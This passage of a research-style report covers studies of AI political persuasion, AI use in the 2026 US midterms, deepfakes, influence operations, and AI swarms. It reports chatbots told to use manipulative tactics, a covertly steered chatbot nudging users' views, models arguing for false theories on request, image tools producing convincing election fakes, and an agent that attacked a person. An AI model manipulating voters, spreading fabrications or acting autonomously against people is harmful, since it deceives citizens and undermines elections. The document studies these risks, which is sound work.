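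In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots against competitive debaters and professional canvassers, and found that the amount of text mattered a great deal. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

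| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 12.9 |

No person in the first two experiments, including the debaters, scored above the AI average. But the chatbots wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the chatbots to human length and speed, the chatbots did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

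Models that already write faster than anyone can read will probably gain little from more speed. A campaign might also find that speed hard to use. Few people want 294 words at a time in a text message or on their doorstep, and a chatbot that has to be brief may be no better than a well-prepared volunteer. The chatbot would still be far cheaper and could talk to thousands of people at once.

The listeners' judgments of whether their partner had made things up were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. So voters are unlikely to protect themselves by noticing the errors.

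### Does manipulation work better?

A malicious user might tell a chatbot to use guilt or fear instead of evidence. Google DeepMind researchers tested this with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). They gave two versions of the model the same hidden goal, but told only one to use manipulative tactics. A control group read one-sided information cards.

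On public policy, the version with the instruction used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies, and the version without it did so in 8.8%. Both changed opinions more than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition, but neither clearly increased donations. The two versions did not differ significantly on any of these measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes, while attacks on other people or groups were correlated with larger ones. These correlations don't establish causes. For example, the model may have turned to fear when somebody was already resisting.

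Like the test of made-up claims, this suggests that dishonest methods add little in a short political chat. It is weaker evidence about long relationships with a chatbot, or about lonely and frightened people, whom the researchers did not study separately. The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so an experiment on Americans may not predict well what would happen in an Indian election.

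### Persuading people about candidates

Voters know more about presidential candidates than about most policies, so their opinions of candidates should be harder to change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, around the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In each country, a chatbot argued for one of the two main candidates. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, more than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with the model.

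Participants also said whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. The table compares people whose chatbot supported the candidate with those whose chatbot supported the rival.

| Candidate | Difference in stated votes, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Kamala Harris (US) | 3.1 |
| Donald Trump (US) | 2.2 |
| Mark Carney (Canada) | 8.4 |
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | 9.8 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski (Poland) | 9.5 |
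| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | 6.3 |

The comparison is between two opposing chatbots, so it overstates what one campaign could achieve alone. Among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, the share intending to vote for her rose by 2.1 points. The pro-Trump chatbot added 1.4 points for him. The effects were probably smaller in the United States because nearly everyone there already had a firm opinion of Trump.

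The chatbot supporting Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, was also less persuasive without facts. It normally raised participants' stated intention to vote for him by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). The warning could have made them more wary, or encouraged them to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

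### From opinions to actions

People who change their opinion don't always act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a chatbot made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points in another.

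Across 15 combinations of model and conversation style, the chatbots' effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with their effect on signatures (a correlation of 0.05). Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of eight for getting signatures. The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support a cause, but got signatures mostly from people who already did.

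So AI may be more useful for mobilising supporters than for converting opponents. Lin and colleagues found a hint of this. American participants who were not already certain to vote rated themselves 4 to 5 points more likely to do so after talking to a chatbot for their own candidate than after talking to one for the rival. However, saying that one will vote takes no effort, and actually voting takes more effort than signing a petition online.

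Persuasion also wears off. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third of the shift in opinions of American candidates remained after several weeks, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. The researchers who had tested the debaters questioned their participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

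A small effect that lasts for months is good evidence that participants were not just being polite to the researchers when they first answered. But a campaign would want to hold its conversations in the final weeks, when rival campaigns are also busiest.

### From the laboratory to the ballot box

To estimate how many votes a chatbot could win, one can multiply five factors:

votes gained = *N* × *t* × *e* × *r* × *c*

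In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. Suppose one campaign in such a race advertises a chatbot to every voter.

| Factor | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, voters | 6,000,000 | Roughly the number in Florida in 2000 |
| *t*, share who talk to the chatbot | 0.9% | 73 of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement by Chen and colleagues |
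| *e*, effect on stated vote | 2.1 points | The pro-Harris chatbot |
| *r*, share of the effect that lasts | One third | American participants, some weeks later |
| *c*, share that becomes real votes | 14% | Experts' median estimate for video advertisements |

About 54,000 people would talk to the chatbot. About 1,130 would change their stated vote, about 380 of those changes would last, and about 53 would become actual votes. If all 53 people had otherwise planned to vote for the other candidate, the gap would narrow by 106 votes, which is not enough to change the result.

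The last factor, 14%, has the weakest evidence because nobody has checked a participant's actual ballot. It comes from a survey in which Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in an experiment would carry over to the real world. If every lasting change became a vote, the gap could close by about 760 votes, and Florida would have gone the other way. In a race with a margin of one percentage point, or 60,000 votes, the campaign would have to convert more than half of the people who talked to its chatbot.

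A local referendum that few people have thought about could be more vulnerable than a presidential race. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot that argued openly with Americans about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, moved support for a hypothetical ballot proposal by 21 percentage points. The same calculation with 21 points instead of 2.1 gives about 530 votes.

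The calculation also assumes that only one side has a chatbot. If both campaigns reach equally many people, their effects mostly cancel out, leaving only the advantage of the more persuasive chatbot. That advantage should shrink as capable models become available to everybody, unless one side has far more money to spend on getting people to talk to its chatbot.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

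Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertising. They recruited people to talk to the chatbot through an advertisement on Meta's platforms, the same kind of advertisement with an offer of $1, and a paid survey panel. They assumed that each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, so gaining one supporter would take 20 conversations. With the advertisement that didn't offer $1, each conversation cost $3.68, or about $74 per supporter.

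The comparison depends heavily on how much of each effect is assumed to survive outside an experiment. Chen and colleagues assumed that all of the chatbots' effect would survive but only 1% of the videos' effect, which was the most pessimistic answer in their survey of experts. With the median answer of 14%, a video campaign would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If 14% of the chatbots' effect survived as well, their cost would rise to between $340 and $530 per persuaded voter.

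The discount should probably be smaller for chatbots than for videos, since people who click on an advertisement and start typing are at least paying attention. But Chen and colleagues saw signs that people who arrived through Meta engaged less than the survey panel did. Nobody yet seems to know which method is cheaper.

Running the model cost about five cents per conversation, and nearly all the rest was spent finding someone willing to talk. A free model would cut the $3.68 by only slightly more than 1%. A more persuasive model would save more, because a campaign would need fewer conversations for each supporter, but a cheaper way of reaching people would save the most. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that some campaigns are now trying AI-written text messages. These campaigns already have many voters' phone numbers.

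Chatbots were also hard to use on a large scale. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the advertisement with the $1 offer to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The survey panel had only about 110,000 active American users, enough for about 5,500 votes.

### Paid participants and ordinary users

Researchers found all of the large effects in people they had paid to take part. Outside a study, most people would ignore a chatbot that brought up the minimum wage. The British participants showed some real interest by staying for seven exchanges on average, when they could have left after two with their full fee. But they had signed up for a survey, which most voters never do.

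The reply to this objection is that people now choose to ask chatbots political questions. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans are turning to AI for election information. She cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information.

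Such questions are still a small part of what people ask chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. If Americans had 100 million chatbot conversations a day (an invented figure), the smaller share would be 10,000 requests for voting advice daily. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics to be the most engaged and the hardest to persuade. That seems right for most, but perhaps not for those who ask a chatbot whom to vote for.

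These people are talking to a chatbot that campaigns don't control, so the company that runs it can reach them more easily than a campaign can. To see what such a company could do in secret, Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three states to use it. The chatbot ran normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the researchers had it argue against some users' opinions on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

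Raising the subject in passing had very little effect. Support for the hypothetical ballot proposal moved by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, compared with 21 points after the single open conversation. Four in ten of the targeted users never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Lack of exposure was only part of the reason; a passing remark is also a much weaker argument than a whole debate. People with more openings for the subject had over twice as many conversations that mentioned it, and they were no more persuaded.

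Users rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people, but it would lose customers and be easier to catch.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world. The field experiment supports this, but the lack of visible cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could tell from an election result that a chatbot had won a campaign 53 extra votes.

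A tiny effect could still matter if it reached enough people. If a fifth of Florida's six million voters (again an invented share) regularly used one company's chatbot, and it secretly moved their votes by 1 point, that would be 12,000 votes, more than twenty times Bush's margin. But the true effect could be zero, and Velez and colleagues expect it to be smaller for a well-known candidate than for a policy few people have thought about.

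This could make the owner of a popular chatbot more dangerous than a campaign with a better model, because the owner already has the audience. But a secret instruction has to affect what the chatbot tells people, so outside auditors can ask it the same political questions every week and look for changes in the answers. Voters don't have this protection against private messages.

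## AI in the 2026 US midterm elections

Most people who want to manipulate an election don't own a popular chatbot, so they have to reach voters through social networks, news sites and advertising. Some run influence operations, which are organised efforts to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind them. Before the midterms of 3 November 2026, a group of researchers warned that AI could soon run such operations with hardly any people involved.

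### The forecast of AI swarms

The warning concerned AI swarms, large sets of AI-run accounts that work together. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a swarm by five features:

1. Its agents keep lasting identities and memories.
2. They pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to the way people and platforms respond.
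4. They need little human oversight.
5. They can work across several platforms.

Older bots can be spotted because they tend to post nearly the same thing at nearly the same time, which independent people rarely do. An account in an AI swarm could have its own face, slang and posting habits, and could spend months in an online community before mentioning an election. One operator might run thousands of these accounts, test many versions of a message and keep the versions that worked.

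Schroeder and colleagues worry most about fake consensus. People form opinions partly from what others seem to think, so a swarm active in many communities could make a fringe view look like the majority's. The researchers also expect swarms to harass politicians and journalists until they withdraw from public life, discourage selected groups from voting, and fill the web with false text that later AI models learn from. In the extreme case, swarms would spread so much doubt about courts and electoral commissions that the public would accept a postponed election or a rejected result.

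These predictions depend heavily on whether social networks keep rewarding engagement regardless of who produces it. People may also respond by relying more on professional news.

The baseline is Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which Internet Research Agency staff ran the accounts. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the views, and the operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. If, for illustration, 10 million users had seen the posts 100 million times in total, the most exposed 100,000 would have seen an average of 700 posts each and everyone else about three.

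Schroeder and colleagues think AI can overcome the cost and slowness of human staff. That would produce more posts, but if they went to the same 1% of users, most voters would still see almost none of them, so a swarm would have to reach new readers. The researchers also point out that the Russians wanted to spread distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout could miss.

Most reports from the 2026 campaign show that someone used AI. Fewer show that many voters saw the AI-generated content, and evidence that it changed votes or trust in elections is much harder to find.

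### Deepfake celebrities

In early September, Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, warned of AI-made videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appeared to tell Americans not to vote for Democrats. The project attributed the videos to a Russian bot network called Matryoshka, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). The network posted them on X under the logos of real news outlets.

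Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, who sit on the intelligence committees, later said that a classified report on Russian interference described Moscow using AI to undermine trust in individual candidates and in the elections as a whole. Both men are Democrats and the public can't read the report, so their description alone might not convince a sceptical Republican. The intelligence agencies had found no proven attempt to hack election systems or campaign networks.

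Few people probably saw such clips. Posts from Russian bots showed tens or hundreds of thousands of views, but Bloomberg found that fake engagement had inflated the figures. A clip could reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then gain none, with almost no likes or reposts. A video that people were sharing would have kept gaining views and drawn some reactions.

There is no known effect on voters. AI made the videos cheaper to produce and probably more convincing than a made-up quotation under a photograph, but it did not give the network an audience.

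### The accusation against James Talarico

In a more successful Russian operation, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of sexual assault. The video appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in the state, and was probably made with AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports an audience of more than 850,000 in the first day, after which X suspended the account that posted the video. Meduza reports more than 1.3 million views for one post. Some of those views may be fake, as Bloomberg found with other Russian posts.

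Researchers, including the social network analysis company Graphika, attributed the video to Storm-1516, a group with links to Russian military intelligence. In 2024, the group had spread a similar false accusation about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president. It has long made fake whistleblower videos, only some of which are deepfakes. The group could have used an actor to play the accuser, so AI mainly removed the need to find one.

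AI played a larger role after the video appeared. Almost 24 hours later, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked chatbots whether Talarico faced any such accusation. Two of them, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, repeated the false story. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, also repeated it and cited pages that did not mention the story.

By then, somebody had accused him, so a bare "no" would also have been wrong. A good answer would have explained that the accusation came from an unverified video. But when a claim is new, reliable sources have usually published nothing about it, and whoever invented it can fill the gap. Researchers call this a data void. Search engines have had the same problem for years and sometimes returned Kremlin propaganda on subjects that few others had written about.

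Schroeder and colleagues had predicted that propagandists would contaminate chatbots through their training data, which would affect answers only after the next round of training. In the Talarico case the contamination took a day, so the chatbots presumably got the claim directly from the web. This faster method is also easier to counter, because a company can have its chatbot warn users when the sources are few or poor. Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards in September.

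NewsGuard's test did not measure how many Texans asked chatbots about the election, but the potential audience was large. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race. Two in five had already received election details from an AI search summary, though only 1% called AI their most credible source. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in making American elections look bad, but the survey is American.

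It is unclear whether Storm-1516 meant to influence the chatbots or did so by accident, but American campaigners are trying to influence them deliberately. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has launched a platform that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. The Center for Campaign Innovation, a right-wing group, studies which sources the models cite. Its director, Eric Wilson, told The Atlantic, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now". Getting a chatbot to describe a candidate correctly is legitimate, but a foreign operation can study the same sources and plant lies in them.

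Talarico won. The accusation therefore did not defeat him, though it may have cost him votes that he turned out not to need.

### Seven journalists who did not exist

In October OpenAI said it had stopped an Iranian operation that used seven invented journalists. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives used ChatGPT to create the personas and write their articles, and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the stories seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

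The Iranians did not need fake view counts, because a story in a real newspaper reaches that paper's readers and gains some of its credibility. The number of people who read the stories is unknown. The outlets were spread around the world, so many of the articles probably never reached an American voter, and nobody has shown that the articles changed anyone's mind.

Propagandists did this before they had language models. Russia placed articles by an invented author in American alternative media in 2016, and in 2020 it recruited real freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for. But freelancers can become suspicious, talk or quit. A small team of fluent writers could also have produced the 100 stories, which come to only about 14 per invented reporter. ChatGPT probably helped most by letting people produce native-sounding English that they could not write themselves.

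Using a commercial chatbot also got the operation caught. An open-weight model would have avoided that risk, but an editor could still have exposed the Iranians by asking for a video call, although good live deepfakes are making that test less reliable.

### Advertisements with invented scenes

American campaigns, not foreign governments, made the largest known use of AI in the midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI. By mid-October the project had found 220, with more than $137 million spent on them, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. After the election, the total was $187 million, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

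The project considers its October figure almost certainly too low, because AI use is hard to detect. But the advertisements counted as "enhanced" may include some in which AI did very little. The $137 million spent on the 220 advertisements, an average of over $600,000 each, includes the cost of promoting them, so it is a poor measure of what they cost to make.

These sums are small compared with the rest of American campaign spending. According to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), the two sides spent $463 million on advertising in Senate races alone in the two weeks from 28 September. AI advertisements had cost less than a third of that over the whole cycle up to mid-October.

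Republican campaigns and their allies made more than 80% of the AI-generated advertisements, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). The share was 90% according to Deck's post-election figures. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Republicans said AI advertisements were cheaper and easier to make than ordinary ones. AI also let them show events that never happened, such as an opponent appearing beside Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two Democrats whom many conservatives dislike.

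Some of the attacks used religion or ethnicity. One advertisement shows Abdul El-Sayed, a Muslim Democrat running for the Senate, laughing at cards with the slogans "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". Another shows James Fishback, who ran in Florida's Republican primary for governor, hosting a party where Iranian leaders slash at a Star of David with scimitars. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made videos mocking Talarico within several days. PolitiFact reported that in one of them, a lifelike Talarico calls Jesus "a radical feminist" and talks of reckoning with his whiteness.

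The El-Sayed advertisement is the closest of these to the hate images from India. It links a Muslim to terrorism through a scene that nobody witnessed, and it could make viewers more hostile to Muslims who aren't candidates. No one has measured whether it did. The Talarico videos are closer to satire, although satire usually makes clear that the words are invented.

Campaign operatives told Axios that most voters can now tell what is real, and that a campaign caught misleading people risks a backlash. Others feared that voters would find the advertisements annoying. The operatives had a professional interest in these claims and offered no measurements to support them.

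Many people almost certainly saw these advertisements, since campaigns paid to show them, but their effect is less clear. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes an election in which Republicans suffered "bruising" losses at every level. Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning to use AI and had much left to try.

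The losses are weak evidence that the advertisements failed, because the party might have lost by more without them. In Texas, pro-Democratic groups and candidates accounted for only 27% of the Senate advertising money in those two weeks, and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, still won. Plenty of conventional advertising failed there too. Measuring the effect of AI would require showing one random group of voters an AI-made attack and another group an ordinary advertisement making the same claim.

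### Chatbots and fake election pictures

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested whether popular AI tools would help people deceive voters. Between February and August 2026, its researchers gave six chatbots false claims about rigged machines, mass voter fraud and voting by non-citizens, drawing on the profiles and posts of real election deniers. All six refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure, Ahmed reports. They made some small mistakes. For example, Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

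That is reassuring for a voter who asks whether a rumour is true. But propagandists are still a concern, because most of the newer models in the conspiracy experiments argued for a false theory when researchers told them to.

Every image, video and audio tool the center tested produced convincing fakes, including depictions of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. According to Grok's reply to the researchers, election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities.

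When the researchers repeated the image tests in October, some safeguards had improved and others had got worse:

| Tool | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Consistently made cartoons |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | No visible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

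One company's image tool became safer while two other companies' tools became less safe. Capability can't explain the difference, because image models generally get better over time, but the companies' own decisions probably can. One company's caution only partly protects voters. When asked for a picture that included ballots, Runway, a video and image company, replaced them with ordinary mail, but Gemini put the ballots back.

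The tests show what people could have made, but not whether anyone used such pictures in the campaign. Long before 2026, a forger could produce a government memo with a word processor. Realistic photographs of an invented event used to take more skill, so AI probably helps forgers more with those.

The center also asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. Most answered incorrectly, sometimes about images they had made themselves. California's AI Transparency Act now requires companies to attach information about an image's origin and to offer free detection tools, but the chatbots still failed when the researchers tested them again after the law took effect. A company's official detector may do better than its chatbot, but a voter who sees a shocking picture is more likely to ask the chatbot already on her phone than to look for a separate tool.

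### Votes and trust

People had much the same fears before the 2024 US presidential election, the first since AI generators became widely available. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, PolitiFact reported, and a federal agency published guidance for election officials. VICE reported that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections.

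Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 election deepfakes from 2024 and found that half were not meant to deceive. They concluded that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, by means such as ordinary editing software or an actor, and that such "cheap fakes" worked as well. Some of the most striking deepfakes were openly artificial. NPR (2024) reported that Indonesia's Golkar party used a deepfake of the dead dictator Suharto to endorse its candidates, and nobody could have thought he was alive.

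Their conclusion still applies to much of what happened in 2026. It fits the Talarico accusation well, but the celebrity videos less well, because few propagandists could have hired a convincing Cher impersonator. It also doesn't cover chatbots that repeat a lie to people who ask about it, where AI helps to spread a falsehood that could just as easily have started as a fake made without AI.

Romania's 2024 presidential election seems to be only weak evidence that AI can change an election result. The Constitutional Court annulled the election that December, after Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won the first round. Declassified intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him that involved thousands of accounts and paid influencers. The court objected to undeclared funding and to the hidden use of digital technology, including AI. But it did not establish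 how many votes the campaign had changed, and people can coordinate accounts and pay influencers without AI.

The annulment is nonetheless the nearest real event to the worst outcome that Schroeder and colleagues describe, in which a democracy sets aside an election. Officials annulled the first round because they found manipulation, not because a swarm had made the public doubt the courts, but voters still lost a completed vote. An operation that moves few votes can do a lot of harm if the authorities then have to choose between accepting a tainted result and cancelling it.

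Trust in an election is harder to measure than votes. In a March 2026 Marist poll, 85% of Americans said AI-made political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. They made this prediction before seeing most of the campaign, so it doesn't show that they trusted the election less afterwards, or that AI was the reason if they did. Politicians who call elections rigged may well have damaged trust more than AI did.

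It is still reasonable to worry about AI fakes. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), experts say that voters might start to doubt things that are real. A politician caught on video could then dismiss the recording as a deepfake. One person NPR interviewed after the 2024 elections described a "polluting of the information ecosystem" in which people "just started to give up". If this loss of trust is the main harm, news about fakes adds to it, as do the fakes themselves. Schroeder and colleagues suspect that, for this reason, some propagandists would be happy to be exposed.

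### How much of a swarm has appeared

| Feature of a swarm | Closest case in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | Iran's seven invented journalists | Evidence that AI agents ran the personas themselves |
| Shared goal, varied content | Matryoshka's videos of different celebrities | Evidence that AI did the coordinating |
| Real-time adaptation | None known | Any documented example |
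| Little human oversight | None known | Any documented example |
| Work across platforms | Iran's stories in many outlets; the Talarico claim on X and in chatbots | Agents that moved between platforms on their own |

The documented operations had parts of three features, and people seem to have planned each operation. Existing agents have the individual abilities. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh kept one identity, reacted to replies and worked for days with little supervision, but it was a single agent in a dispute about code.

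Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, likewise find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect teams of people and AI to come first, with people providing strategy, local knowledge and access to platforms, and AI translating messages, varying them and producing them in volume. Iran's journalists fit that description. Schroeder and colleagues also cite experiments in which small open-weight models on ordinary hardware made it faster and cheaper to produce short political posts in a persona's voice, though nobody has tested such models in a real campaign.

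A good swarm would be hard to detect, so the lack of recorded cases doesn't prove that none existed. Researchers may have caught only the clumsy operations. But if Russia had a swarm that could win real followers, its other networks probably wouldn't keep faking their view counts.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to check continuously for suspicious coordination between accounts, with public audits, rather than judge whether each post is true. Platforms would not have to rule on political claims, but there would be false alarms, because real supporters often post similar things at the same time after a debate or a scandal. For Matryoshka, a much simpler check might have been enough, since X could search its own data for posts with 200,000 views in an hour and almost no likes. X might not want to do this, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that a platform uses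 to sell advertising.

### Disclosure laws and federal coordination

At least 29 states now prohibit or restrict AI in campaign advertising, according to FiftyPlusOne. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, say many ads do not disclose their use of AI because state laws vary. More than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclosure, according to a report cited by Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Some of these videos broke no law because they ran in states that did not require a label.

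A label would help most with lifelike scenes such as Talarico's invented speech. It would help less with the picture of El-Sayed with his cards, which, like the hate cartoons from India, can influence people who know it is fake. It would not help against Storm-1516, which has no reason to obey Texas law. Labels could also slightly help people who spread unlabeled fakes, if voters came to assume that anything without a label was real.

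Even so, requiring a label threatens free speech much less than a ban does, because it barely burdens an honest campaign and leaves the advertisement up. A ban on AI-made likenesses could also stop obvious parody, and the officials enforcing it might be running for re-election themselves.

A national rule would remove the gaps between states, but federal policy has moved in the other direction. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome" and told the Commerce Department to consider withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, Xinhua reported. The order covers AI laws in general, so its effect on election labels is uncertain. The AI industry is also spending heavily. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz,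 reportedly spent $8 million in a congressional primary against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Schroeder and colleagues add that politicians who spread misleading material themselves may not want to restrict a tool that helps them.

*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who said that cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies weakened before the midterms. This cooperation matters most in the first hours after a fake appears. A prompt public statement about the Talarico video might have filled the data void before the chatbots repeated the accusation, and a warning to X might have led it to suspend the account sooner. Graphika, NewsGuard and university researchers did much of this work in public, but they can't see classified intelligence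 and have no official channel to county election offices.

Closer cooperation also carries risks. An administration could call true but embarrassing stories foreign disinformation, or press platforms to remove its critics' posts. Public warnings can also draw attention to an operation that had failed to find an audience. The deepfake celebrities may have reached more Americans through news reports than through Matryoshka's bots. Officials could limit both risks by publishing their evidence and by warning platforms and candidates privately about obscure fakes.

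## How the harms grow as models improve and spread

A better or cheaper model does the most damage where it removes the obstacle that had stopped people from causing harm, and that obstacle differs from case to case. Russian operatives made convincing videos in 2026 but had to fake their view counts. Once a free button for making sexualised pictures became popular on X, users made millions of them within days.

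### What held each harm back

The table uses the letters of the expected-harm formula: *N* is the number of people with access, *a* is the share of them who try, *s* is the share of that group who succeed, *v* is the number of victims per success and *d* is the harm to each victim.

| Case | Who acted | What the AI supplied | Factor it mainly raised | What still limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
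| Stalking | Former partners and obsessive strangers | Encouragement, false reports, fake profiles | *d*, perhaps *a* | The stalker's own time; the police |
| Identifying anonymous people | Researchers | Hours of detective work for a few dollars | *a* and *v*; *s* with newer models | How much the targets had revealed |
| The attack on Scott Shambaugh | An agent with an inattentive operator | Research, writing and publishing | *a*, potentially *v* | A victim who could answer back |
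| Grok's pictures | Ordinary users of X | A free tool that also published the result | *N* and *a* | X's charges and restrictions |
| Hate images in India | Hindu nationalist accounts and a party | Cheap pictures and videos | Possibly *v*, but nobody has measured it | The size of the accounts' audiences |
| Monitoring of Uyghurs | Chinese officials and contractors | Reading, translation, profiles | *v* | Models' poor Uyghur; officials' time |
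| Persuasion experiments | Researchers | Many factual claims, very fast | *s* | Finding voters willing to talk |
| The 2026 midterms | Foreign operatives and American campaigns | Cheap videos, fluent articles | *a*, perhaps *s* | Voters' attention |

The fourth column is partly guesswork, because nobody has measured all five factors with and without AI in any of these cases. The evidence is best for Grok, where the number of pictures rose with the publicity and fell when X began charging. For the experiments, the column shows which factor would rise if someone used the same method to do harm.

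The last column is more useful for predicting future harms. Some actors were limited by the labour involved. The stalker had to make his own phone calls, the investigator had to read hundreds of comments, and the police force didn't have enough people who knew Uyghur. Better models can do that work. But a better model doesn't give a propagandist any followers, and X's decision to charge for pictures didn't depend on how well Grok drew them.

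Removing one limit can also expose another, as when the police platform in Xinjiang found suspects faster than officials could investigate them.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones differ because they use different tests. Epoch AI and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, each use a different index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for particular skills.

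| What the test covers | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Length of task | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
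| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

A developer can train a model on questions like those in a public test, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how well it handles unfamiliar work. Nobody seems to have measured the lag for harassment or propaganda.

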